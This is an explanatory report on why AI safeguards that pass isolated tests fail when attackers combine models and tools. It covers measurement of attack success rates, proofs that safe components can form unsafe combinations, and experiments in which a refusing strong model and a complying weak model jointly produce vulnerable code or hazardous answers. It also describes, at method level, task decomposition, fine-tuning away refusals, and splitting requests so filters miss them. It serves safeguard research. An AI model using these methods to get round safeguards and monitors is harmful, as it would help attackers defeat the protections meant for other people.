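# Why AI safeguards that pass tests alone fail when attackers combine several tools

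## What a safeguard test measures and what it leaves out

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from misusing AI. Examples include a chatbot's refusal to write malware and an invisible change that a photographer makes to a picture to spoil later attempts to edit it with AI. Developers and researchers usually test safeguards one at a time before relying on them. They give one model a list of harmful requests, or run one editing tool on one protected picture, and count the failures.

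Attackers can combine several tools, or components, by feeding the output of one into the next. A component may be a second AI model, an image tool or an ordinary program, and a chain of components is called a pipeline. A safeguard can pass its own test and still fail to prevent harm when the system it protects is only one component of a pipeline.

### The main kinds of safeguard

Refusal training is the most familiar kind of safeguard. Human raters score a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers that score well, so that it learns to decline harmful requests. Most developers add adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it to resist the attacks that worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, describes adversarial training as nearly universal among leading models but still imperfect, because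 developers can train only against failures they have examples of. To test refusals, an evaluator sends one model a set of harmful requests and records how many it answers, judging each request, or at most each conversation, separately.

Filters, usually AI classifiers, check what users send to a model and what it sends back. They are separate from the model, so a company can offer the same model with or without them. Anthropic did roughly this in 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. On Fable 5, requests on some topics go to a less capable model, which happens on average in under 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5, which went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, has the safeguards lifted in some areas. In OpenAI's software kit for building agents, the builder of each application, rather than OpenAI, writes the actual guardrail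 rules, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). A filter test therefore describes one product in one configuration, and the same model may behave quite differently in another.

Developers can also try to remove a dangerous subject from a model, either by filtering it out of the training data or by applying "unlearning" methods afterwards to suppress what the model has learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering can be ten times more effective at preventing later harmful retraining than defences added after training. Current unlearning methods often lack that robustness. Evaluators check removal by asking the model questions about the subject, or by asking an image model to produce the removed content, and they assume that the model's parameters will not change.

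Two safeguards for images change the file itself. A protective perturbation is a small, usually invisible change to a picture that disrupts later editing, imitation or tracing by AI. A watermark is a subtle pattern that lets a detector recognise AI-generated content and sometimes identify the system it came from. The basic test of a perturbation runs an AI tool on both the protected file and the original, then compares the results. For a watermark, the tester runs the detector. Both tests cover only the version of the file tested, not versions altered afterwards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some modifications remove watermarks.

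The remaining safeguards depend on people and companies watching what others do. Platforms that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take down models modified for harmful purposes. This stops many casual users, although a determined one can look for a copy elsewhere. Companies that run models on their own servers can monitor accounts and close those that show signs of malicious use. A test of account monitoring typically replays one account's activity and checks whether the monitor raises an alarm. Such a test does not cover someone who spreads the same activity over several accounts or companies.

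The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes safeguards within the system, safeguards that control who gets access, and maintenance measures that keep both effective over time. It recommends that developers first state what the safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the attackers they have in mind and the assumptions they make. Developers then gather evidence, for instance through red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The red team can attack all the safeguards together or one component at a time. Attacking them together gives clearly better evidence about the product, but such a test covers only the developer's own system and safeguards, so it can still leave out the attacker's other tools.

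### How evaluators compute attack success rate

Testers usually summarize such a test with the attack success rate, the share of attempted harmful tasks that the attacker completes. If testers pursue 200 harmful goals and achieve 30, the rate is 15 percent. Deciding what counts as an attempt or a success is harder than calculating the rate, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on those decisions.

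Their first point is that the name misleads. The rate normally counts goals, and an attacker may get many tries at each goal. Let *p* be the chance that a single try succeeds. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* at 1 percent, the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds is 98 percent. The number 392 comes from a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported an 89 percent success rate for a new attack method and 31 percent for an established one. The new method had 392 tries at each goal, while the established one had a single final output. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two figures measure different things, not that the new method is worse. They also found that repeating unaltered harmful requests 50 times each succeeded for 83 percent of the requests on a small version of Llama 2, an older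 open-weight model.

The number of attempts matters just as much when interpreting headline figures about safeguards. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of about 7 percent per attempt would produce that figure. Both figures would accurately describe the same safeguard, but the 7 percent figure makes it seem much safer.

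Somebody also has to judge each result. Often the judge is another AI model, and its mistakes feed into the rate. Writing α for the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α)),

where the true-positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and the false-positive rate is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, both with a true rate of 50 percent and both scored by a judge that is right 80 percent of the time. One comes out at 46 percent and the other at 60, purely because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each.

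The list of goals can be faulty too. Chu and colleagues built a set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests, ten of them about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked those ten against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that plainly broke no rule. A model that answers those two does nothing wrong, but its attack success rate still goes up.

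Some evaluators define success more strictly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns monitors for Google's Gemini models, counts an attack as successful only if it gets past the monitor and the model's answer is harmful with respect to the original request. The second condition excludes attacks that get past the monitor because rewording made the request harmless.

Even a carefully computed rate holds only under stated conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues include the attacker's resources, information and constraints in the definition of what the rate estimates. They exclude attacks that rely on fine-tuning or on access to a model's parameters, because those need a different set-up. An isolated test usually assumes one attacker using one system, and its goals are whole harmful requests. If an attacker could reach the same end by collecting several harmless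 answers, the test would not detect it, and the measured rate could be zero. The rate also does not measure misuse uplift, which is what the system adds to what the attacker already had.

### Open-weight models, fine-tuning, adapters and agents

Much of what an attacker might add to a pipeline is freely available, including open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that turn an input into an output) anyone can download, run privately and alter. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that releasing a model this way can't be undone. A company can open a closed model later, but it can't recall an open one or keep track of what people do with the copies. The filters and account monitoring on the company's servers don't cover a copy on someone else's computer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*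 puts open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed models in ability.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. People do it for ordinary reasons, such as improving medical notes or supporting a minority language, but it can also undo refusal training. In Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), Peter Henderson described early experiments in which fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples overrode many of the safety features of two models. Even fine-tuning on a popular, harmless dataset weakened those features. One model was closed, but its owner offered fine-tuning as a service, so keeping a model's parameters secret does not by itself prevent this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) draws the same conclusion for any model whose owner allows fine-tuning.

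An adapter is a small file that a user loads alongside a model to change its behaviour. It can hold the result of fine-tuning, and its small size makes the customisation easy to store and share. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several studies of safety removal, including one in which researchers used an adapter method to undo the safety training of a large open-weight model. A test of the original model does not cover the model with an adapter loaded, and new adapters can appear long after the test.

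The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described agents as systems that make longer-term plans, operate semi-autonomously and use tools such as web browsers and external databases. The institute also lists new agent frameworks, the software that surrounds a model, among the outside developments that may let users draw new capabilities from the model. An evaluation can therefore go out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

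### The case that safety is not a property of a model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think better testing would not be enough to fill these gaps. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024, they argued that, with few exceptions, one cannot ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how someone will use it.

Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal information or access. A phishing email may tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The text is that of an ordinary work email. The malicious part is the attachment or a linked web page, and the attacker doesn't have to show either to the model that writes the text. To rule out phishing emails through the model alone, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails. Disinformation poses the same problem, because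 a propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories accurately and add the misleading framing afterwards.

In these cases, the model follows its own rules. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish such cases from jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules and which developers may be able to fix. Here the model lacks the information that separates a bad use from a good one, and the attacker controls how much of that information it gets. Stricter refusals therefore block more requests for marketing emails and bioengineering homework without stopping an attacker who leaves out the incriminating details.

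Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, extends the argument to pipelines. An attack on a company's employee might involve scanning social media profiles, picking a target, drafting a message and using the stolen login. They argue that the harm comes from how the attacker combines these capabilities, and the plan for combining them exists only in the attacker's own code. They reject giving the model far more information about its users as bad security practice, since it would expose personal data to new attacks.

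They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, and agree that training a model to refuse makes sense there. Their clearest case is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and another is copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They had at first included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader objected. A model can't determine whether the person pictured agreed, just as it can't determine whether an email will be used for phishing. However, a developer can reasonably make a model refuse all nude images, which would hardly be reasonable for emails.

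They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which also work on emails that people write. They also see promise in account monitoring, because an analyst can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps at the attack itself, instead of judging each request as it arrives. They would keep red-teaming, but as an early warning of what attackers can do with the best available tools. They doubt that developers will do this well unprompted, because a company that built the strongest possible attack pipeline around its own model might discover a danger it couldn't fix.

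*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on the safety of frontier AI, by contrast, typically looks at factors beyond any specific application.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objected that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others elsewhere, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Part of this objection is to Narayanan and Kapoor's title, since they say outright that refusal training is not useless, and in 2025 they credited it with slowing down casual attackers. The remaining disagreement is about how much safety work belongs at the model level, and the answer probably varies with the task. A model that writes one email receives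 almost none of the attacker's plan, while an agent that runs a whole operation receives much more of it and so has more information on which to base a refusal, at least until the attacker divides the work differently.

The argument shows how a safeguard can do its job and still fail to prevent harm, but not how often that happens or how much an attacker gains by it. Researchers have begun to measure both and have found, for instance, that people can misuse two models in combination even when each is safe by itself. The question is what passing a test in isolation shows about an attacker who has other tools.

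## Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

A component that passes its test alone may still be dangerous when combined with other tools. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this for a simple mathematical model of AI agents, using only three capabilities and one rule. In the model, two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately can sometimes reach it together. "Non-compositional" means that the safety of the parts does not carry over to the whole.

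### A rule that needs two capabilities

Spera describes a system by its capabilities, such as searching for flights or reading a customer's profile, and by rules under which some capabilities yield others. A rule applies only when the agent has every capability the rule requires. To find everything an agent can reach, one starts with the capabilities it has, adds those the rules yield, and repeats until nothing new appears. The resulting set is the agent's closure, and the agent is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

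Suppose a cupboard has a four-digit code. One agent knows the first two digits (*p*₁), another knows the last two (*p*₂), and the forbidden capability is opening the cupboard (*q*). If we ignore guessing, the only rule is that *p*₁ and *p*₂ together yield *q*. The first agent's closure contains only *p*₁ and the second's contains only *p*₂, because the rule requires both. Each agent is safe on its own, but if they pool what they know, the rule applies and the cupboard opens. Inspecting either agent more closely wouldn't help, because the verdict on each is already correct.

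Engineers often draw such dependencies as a graph, in which an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to obtain the second. Spera shows that no graph of this kind can represent the cupboard, because in a graph of pairwise links, two agents together can reach only what at least one of them can reach alone. Neither agent can open the cupboard alone, so no arrow may lead to *q* from *p*₁ or *p*₂, and the pair looks safe. Adding those arrows would wrongly show that each agent can open it alone.

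As Spera acknowledges, adding an artificial node for "has both halves" can repair the graph. But whoever draws the graph must first think of the combination. An evaluator who checks one tool at a time for whether it enables a given harm is in effect using the graph without that node.

Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, restates the result in Datalog, a language for querying databases with logical rules. Each capability becomes a fact, and the cupboard becomes a one-rule program:

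*p*₁ ∧ *p*₂ ⇒ *q*.

One database contains only *p*₁ and another only *p*₂. The fact *q* doesn't follow from either database alone, but it does follow once they are merged. The translation is exact in both directions, so methods database researchers developed over decades also apply to capability checks. For example, after someone adds a tool, a program can often update the results without recomputing everything.

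The model's basic Datalog rules have no "unless", so adding a fact never cancels a conclusion. In this model, extra capabilities can therefore make a system unsafe but never make it safe again. The rules can't express a component that adds safety, such as a monitor that locks the cupboard when it detects one agent passing digits to another.

### Why a list of approved agents does not work

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no list of approved agents, however strict the approval process, can separate safe pairs from unsafe ones exactly. Their proof uses two kinds of agent. A sender transmits one fixed number and stops. A receiver does something dangerous if its own number arrives, and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone, because a sender never acts dangerously and a receiver without a partner never gets a number. A sender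 and a receiver are dangerous together only if their numbers match.

Suppose a regulator wants a list of senders and receivers such that a pair is safe exactly when both are on the list. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both must be on it. Sender 2 and receiver 1 are also safe together, so they must be on it too. The list then contains sender 1 and receiver 1, which are dangerous together.

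The regulator could still keep a cautious list of approved agents. If it approved senders and no receivers, every approved pair would be safe, but the list would exclude many harmless pairs. The proof therefore does not rule out approving agents one by one, as long as the regulator accepts excluding those harmless pairs.

### An attacker with several models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) sets out a formal threat model for language models used in combination. A threat model states what an attacker has, wants and can do. Here, the attacker has a set of models, *M*, and each model *m* in the set turns a prompt *x* into an output *o* = *m*(*x*). A test *r* defines the attacker's goal, where *r*(*o*) = 1 if *o* is the harmful output the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise.

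The attack proceeds in rounds. Before round *n*, the attacker has a transcript, *τ*, of all the models, prompts and outputs so far, and uses it to choose the next prompt and the next model:

*a*(*M*, *τ*, *r*) = (*x*ₙ, *m*ₙ).

The attacker wins as soon as an output passes the test, and loses after *N* rounds without success. The winning output has to be harmful, but everything before it in the transcript can be harmless, and the model that produces the winning output may have done very little of the work.

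If *M* contains a single model, or several copies of one, this is the ordinary test of one model. A larger set helps the attacker when the models have different strengths. For example, a strong model can do difficult work but refuses harmful requests, while a weak model complies but lacks the skill. Skill and compliance then correspond to the two halves of the code. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, such pairs succeeded far more often than either model alone.

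The comparison with the cupboard is imperfect because a group of agents in Spera's model either can or can't reach the forbidden capability, whereas a weak language model may complete some harmful tasks without help. For language models, the result is therefore a difference between success rates.

That difference is meaningful only if the attacker is bounded (unable to produce the harmful output without the models). An attacker who had already written a harmful program could paste it into a model and ask for a copy, and the copy would pass the test *r*. By that standard, almost any model would be open to misuse, even one that contributed nothing, and a combination of models would look no worse than a single one.

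Jones and colleagues describe two situations in which attackers are bounded. In one, the attacker wants to automate the misuse and must choose a strategy in advance instead of working on each case by hand. In the other, the models can do things no human can. Their experiments mostly concern automation.

The choice of bound affects the result because someone who could easily do the weak model's share by hand gains little from adding a weak model, while a novice or an automated process may gain a lot. The bound serves the same purpose as the baseline in misuse uplift. To find what a strong model adds, one would compare the success rate for the whole set *M* with the rate without the strong model, allowing the same number of rounds in both cases.

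### Harm as information gained from permissible answers

Sometimes an attacker can work out what they want to know by asking a series of permissible questions, even though none of the model's outputs is harmful. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, call this attacker an inferential adversary. They contrast it with a security adversary, who either succeeds or fails at forcing a model to produce a forbidden output. An inferential adversary can succeed partially, by learning some of the information they want.

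Their measure, impermissible information leakage, compares how strongly the attacker believes the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after talking to the model. Writing each belief as a probability, the leakage is

belief after × log(belief after ÷ belief before).

The logarithm measures how many times stronger the belief has become. Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by the final belief because a large relative gain can still leave the attacker ignorant. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but only the first gives the attacker an answer worth acting on. With natural logarithms, the first scores about 2 and the second about 0.02.

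In the cupboard example, scoring the two answers separately greatly understates the leakage. An attacker who knows nothing has a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming the code. Learning either half raises the chance to 1 in 100, which is a leakage of about 0.05 on this measure. Learning both halves makes the attacker certain, which is a leakage of about 9.2. An evaluator who scored the answers separately and added the results would get about 0.1 instead of 9.2.

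Glukhov and colleagues also tested the idea on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They compared an attacker that asked a larger, filtered model harmless-looking questions with one that used an established jailbreak method. The harmless-looking questions drew out more information and triggered the filters less often.

One proposed defence limits expected leakage to a fixed amount, *ε*, for each answer. The leakage from *k* answers is then provably at most *kε* plus a term for dependence between the answers. Under some conditions that term is zero, and the bound is just *kε*. The developer can't rely on the model's memory of earlier questions, because an attacker can start a fresh conversation for each one.

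The limit must hold for the worst case in a stated set of attackers with different prior beliefs, so it depends heavily on which attackers are included. For an attacker who already has half of the code, learning the other half raises the chance of naming the full code from 1 in 100 to certainty. That is a leakage of about 4.6, half the 9.2 leaked by the full code. A developer who considered only attackers who know nothing might set the limit at 0.05 per answer, and the model could then reveal both halves without exceeding it.

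A strict limit makes the model less useful. Glukhov and colleagues prove an upper bound on what an honest user can learn from an answer under such a limit. The bound is low when the user needs the knowledge that the developer must withhold. A caretaker who has forgotten the first two digits needs the same information as a thief, so a model that tells the thief nothing can't help the caretaker either. Someone who asks how to oil the lock may lose very little.

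Glukhov and colleagues draw a parallel with data privacy. Organisations once tried to protect people by removing their names from datasets, but others could still identify people by combining the data with other sources. Researchers responded with differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to limit what a release can reveal about any one person. An AI version of differential privacy seems harder to put into practice, because the developer must specify the forbidden questions, their answers and what attackers already believe. Multiple-choice tests supply the questions and answers, but an open-ended task, such as writing a working program, usually has no single correct answer for which to measure an attacker's belief.

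### How much the proofs establish

Spera's counterexample is deliberately minimal, and the mathematics behind it is old. Spera notes that logicians knew the same effect from rules with several conditions, and that security researchers have studied for decades how people gain unauthorised access by combining permissions. The application to AI agents is new. A single counterexample is enough to show that combining safe parts doesn't guarantee a safe whole, but it doesn't show how many real combinations are dangerous.

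Spera found that 42.6 percent of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. The figure was 47.4 percent in one benchmark and 36.5 percent in the other. These rates don't measure how often combining capabilities causes harm, because many combinations can be harmless. For example, a travel itinerary may require both a flight and a hotel booking.

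In the Datalog paper, Spera describes 38.2 percent of the sequences with joint dependencies as cases in which two safe sets of facts together yield something forbidden. In the original study, however, Spera counted cases in which a planning program started a step before all its inputs were ready. Those are scheduling errors, so the figure doesn't measure how often safe agents become dangerous together.

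The theorem also assumes that the rules for combining capabilities are already known. Once someone has written down that two halves of a code open a cupboard, the danger is obvious. For real AI systems, nobody has a complete list of what capabilities can do together, and finding the dangerous combinations takes experiments.

Franco and Gershenson prove that any program can be split into two programs, neither of which does the same thing as the original. This result is less general than it first looks, because one program only re-encodes the input, while the other decodes it and does nearly all the original work. The second program counts as harmless only because they define danger as behaving exactly like a known dangerous program. A competent reviewer might well recognise what it does.

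Spera also writes that better component design cannot repair the failure, but the theorem does not prove this. The designer of the first agent could remove its half of the code, and the cupboard would stay shut. Honest users would also lose that half, which is the same loss of usefulness that Glukhov and colleagues describe. The theorem does show that we cannot conclude a combination is safe merely because each part passed its own test.

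### What would restore a guarantee

The most direct remedy is to examine the combination itself. This is easy in Spera's model, where a checker can pool all the agents' capabilities, compute one closure and look for anything forbidden, in time roughly proportional to the size of the rulebook. *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that every agent skill (an add-on package of instructions and code) in a safe combination is itself safe, but that individually safe skills can still form an unsafe combination.

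Real agents are harder to check than lists of capabilities. Franco and Gershenson show that if agents have limited memory and their tools always finish, a checker that can recognise a dangerous program can in principle determine whether a group of agents is safe. The checker runs the group until it does something dangerous, stops or returns to an earlier state. For an agent whose memory holds *L* numbers, each no larger than *B*, the run may take up to (*B* + 3)^*L* steps. With ten numbers no larger than 7, that is 10 billion steps for one agent and 10 billion squared for two. These are worst cases, and a particular system may be much easier to check, but no known method is fast for every system.

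Another approach is to have each component guarantee something about its behaviour. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates this with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. Suppose the agents are warehouse robots at a narrow aisle, with 1 meaning "enter" and 0 meaning "wait". If each robot may do only what is safe whatever the other does, both must always wait. This is safe, but it rules out the best outcome, in which the first robot enters while the second waits. If the second robot is guaranteed to wait, the first can safely enter.

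Adalat and colleagues call such a set of promises a contract. Together, the promises must imply the safety rule for the whole system, and a checker certifies them all at once so no robot relies on a promise that another robot might be unable to keep. This works for cooperating agents whose designer can enforce the promises. A developer can't get such a promise from an attacker, who chooses the other components and can change them.

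Spera's model suggests a way to avoid relying on promises. It assumes that adding capabilities never makes an unsafe set safe, so every part of a safe set is also safe. One test of a strong AI model with every tool an attacker could realistically obtain could therefore be enough. If the AI model stays safe in that test, it would also be safe against attackers who have only some of those tools, at least where the assumption holds.

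A result showing that a strong model is safe in combination with a pool of other tools would go out of date whenever someone released a new tool that enlarged the pool. Attackers may also be able to cause the harm using the pool alone. In that case, no safeguard on the strong model can make the combination safe, and an evaluator has to measure how much more often attackers succeed when they also have the strong model.

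## Dividing a task between a model that refuses and one that complies

Many harmful tasks combine difficult work that looks harmless with easy work that is harmful. For example, planting a security flaw in a useful program requires writing a working program, which takes skill, and then adding the flaw, which may take only a few changed lines. An attacker can have a strong model write the program, then have a weak model that complies add the flaw that the strong model would refuse to add. The strong model never produces anything harmful, so making it impossible to jailbreak would not prevent this attack.

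The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, so attackers can easily obtain a weak model that complies. It is harder to say how much they gain by pairing it with a stronger model that refuses, because some tasks don't divide neatly and the weak model may be unable to use the help it gets.

### The first measurements

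Jones and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this effect. They released it as a preprint in 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Their main experiment concerned code with a deliberate security flaw, which could do real damage if an attacker got it accepted into a widely used software project. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, wrote 100 programming questions at the level of an advanced class and named three possible security flaws for each, giving 300 examples. An attempt succeeded if the code worked and contained the named flaw.

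Jones and colleagues paired each of three versions of Claude 3, the strong models, with each of five open-weight models, the weak ones. They compared these pairs with two baselines. In the first, a single model received the whole task at once. In the second, a single model did both parts of the divided task. The second baseline matters because dividing a task might help an attacker even without a second model.

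Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus together succeeded on 43 percent of the examples. Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama alone succeeded on 2 percent, or 3 percent when the task was split and it did both parts.

Refusal rates help to explain the gap. Opus refused every request for the whole task. Llama refused 46 percent of them, so its 2 percent success rate reflects refusals as well as lack of skill. When Llama did the two parts separately, it refused only 3 percent of the time but still almost never succeeded, so it mainly lacked skill, which Opus could supply. The weak model also has to comply. Llama 2 13B refused more than 80 percent of the time even when a strong model had done the difficult part, and no pair that included it succeeded on more than 4 percent of the examples.

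Subtracting a weak model's success rate alone from its success rate with Opus gives the misuse uplift that Opus provides. It varies widely among three of the weak models that Jones and colleagues tested:

| Weak model | Alone | Doing both parts itself | With Claude 3 Opus | Misuse uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% | 40.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% | 25.4 points |
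| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 points |

Attackers succeed most often when combining Opus with Mistral, but adding Opus makes the biggest difference with Llama. Mistral alone achieves about half of the combined success rate, so that half is not due to Opus. Dividing the task also did not help by itself, because in the same-model baseline Mistral and Mixtral both did worse when they handled the two parts separately than when they attempted the whole task at once.

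A weak model's ability on its own only partly explains how much it gains. Mistral and Mixtral start from nearly the same rate, but Mistral gains four times as much. Mixtral almost never refused, so its smaller gain seems to come from making poorer use of the code it received. Its 6-point gain could also be due to chance, because the two rates being compared have standard errors of 2.5 and 2.7 points.

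Jones and colleagues conclude that success rises with the ability of both models, but they have less evidence for the effect of the strong model's ability than for the weak model's. Llama 2 70B reached a success rate of 39.0 percent with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, and 42.7 percent with Opus, a difference within the margin of error. Haiku is much cheaper than Opus but provided nearly all the uplift on this task, so an evaluator who examined only a developer's most capable model could miss most of the problem.

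The other three tasks gave similar results:

- **Explicit images.** For nude figures in unrealistic settings, a strong and a weak image model succeeded together 30 percent of the time, while neither exceeded 2 percent alone.
- **Hacking scripts.** Mixtral went from 11 percent alone to 22 percent with Opus on 130 tasks. Here the weak model, rather than a person, worked out how to divide the task.
- **Manipulative tweets.** The pair beat either model alone at writing tweets meant to lower a user's opinion of a politician. Its advantage grew from 5 to 33 percent when the tweets had to work on two users at once. The users were simulations by GPT-4, so the experiment shows little about real persuasion.

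### How far to trust the first results

Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether each attempt succeeded, except for the images, which they labelled by hand. They chose GPT-4 because having security experts label all 12,000 code outputs would have been too expensive. Even some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without AI help.

GPT-4, the judge, could hardly have produced the largest gap by making the same mistakes everywhere. If it had often mistaken failures for successes, Llama alone would have scored well above 2 percent. A more worrying possibility is that GPT-4 was more lenient with the pairs, because their code started from a competent program, where a flaw that doesn't work may look more convincing. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that a judge that makes different mistakes on two systems can create a difference between them. This seems unlikely to explain a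 jump from 2 to 43 percent, but it could matter for a gain as small as Mixtral's.

The questions are also artificial because each asks for a single script, while real software projects are larger and other programmers may review new code. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are for tools that few attackers would now choose.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They report that newer strong models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, do not refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues provide. If a strong model will do the whole task, an attacker doesn't need to divide it. The objection doesn't invalidate the original result, because the Claude 3 models did refuse, but it means the same tasks can't measure the effect on every later model.

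### Designing questions that can show uplift

Brown and colleagues set out to build a test that would measure uplift properly. They define it as

Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*),

where *T* is a set of harmful tasks, *r*_attack is the share completed with the strong model's help, and *r*_weak is the share that the weak model completes when asked directly. If the weak model can already do everything in *T*, the uplift is zero however badly the strong model's safeguards perform.

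Most existing tests are unsuitable for this purpose. Some consist of harmful requests that are easy enough for weak models to handle well, while others contain difficult questions that strong models don't treat as harmful. Two versions of Claude refused fewer than 0.1 percent of the questions in one leading set about hazardous knowledge. Brown and colleagues therefore use only questions that weak models can't answer, that safety-trained strong models refuse, and that a strong model could answer correctly if it were willing. Without the last requirement, the test might include questions that no current model can answer, and a low success rate would not be evidence about safeguards.

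They call the resulting test *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses*. To build it, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice questions to be more harmful and difficult, starting with 4,800 candidates in biology. Three strong models agreed on an answer to 4,042 of them, and safety-trained versions of Claude refused 1,227 of those. Only 50 of the refused questions, about 1 percent of the original candidates, were also too hard for the weak models. A question counted as too hard if the weak models answered it wrongly in at least four of five runs. An appendix gives a different starting figure of 7,500 candidates over three rounds, which would make the share smaller.

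The small number of surviving questions suggests that there was little room for uplift. The weak models already knew most of what the strong models knew but refused to discuss. The 50 remaining questions are the ones on which a strong model's help matters most, so the uplift on them is much higher than on harmful biology questions in general.

The test also treats an answer as correct if three AI models agree on it. If all three make the same mistake, an attacker gets credit for repeating it. Somewhat reassuringly, Brown and colleagues found that across ten models, scores on the new questions had a correlation of 0.94 with ability on other difficult biology tests.

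### What the test found

GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1.3 percent of the 50 questions when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When Brown and colleagues divided each question between GPT-5 and a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate rose to 45.3 percent. Training the small model to divide questions better raised the rate to 50.6 percent. GPT-5 answered about half of the harmless-looking questions that the small model sent it.

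They also tried four ordinary jailbreaks, allowing every method at most twelve calls to the strong model per question. The best jailbreak against GPT-5 reached 18.7 percent. Other models gave a different picture:

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best result from dividing the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
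| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Jailbreaks did at least as well as dividing the question on four of the seven models. Dividing the question helped most against GPT-5, the model most resistant to jailbreaks. This is consistent with the two attacks exploiting different weaknesses, in which case defending better against one may not help against the other. Brown and colleagues also found that filters detected the divided requests less reliably than the jailbreaks, even when a monitor had access to a user's earlier requests.

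Combining models gave only modest uplift on a smaller set of 15 cybersecurity questions. The strong models refused far fewer of these when asked directly, so an attacker had less to gain by dividing them.

### How guessing affects the figures

The actual uplift is about half or less of the 49-point rise from 1.3 to 50.6 percent, because the questions are multiple choice. With four options, an attacker who knows nothing can guess right 25 percent of the time. GPT-5 scores below that level when asked directly because the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, but an attacker who is refused could still pick an option at random.

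The right baseline is what the weak model achieves without GPT-5. Brown and colleagues describe this as close to guessing, and the weak model scored about 28 to 33 percent when it did all the parts itself. GPT-5 therefore adds roughly 17 to 26 percentage points, depending on the baseline.

A simple correction shows how much the attacker has learned. Suppose the attacker knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. The expected score is

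*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

A score of 50.6 percent corresponds to a *k* of about 34 percent, which means the attacker knows the answers to about a third of the questions and gets the rest of the score from lucky guesses.

Guessing also distorts the comparison with jailbreaks. When a question is divided, the weak model always answers, even if the strong model's output didn't help. A failed jailbreak may produce only a refusal, which scores zero. If all the wrong answers from the best jailbreak of GPT-5 were refusals, and the attacker had guessed each time, its score would have risen from 18.7 to 39 percent. Dividing the question would still score higher, but by 12 points instead of 32. On o3, the same correction could shrink the lead from 12 points to about 1, and on GPT-4o it could put the best jailbreak ahead.

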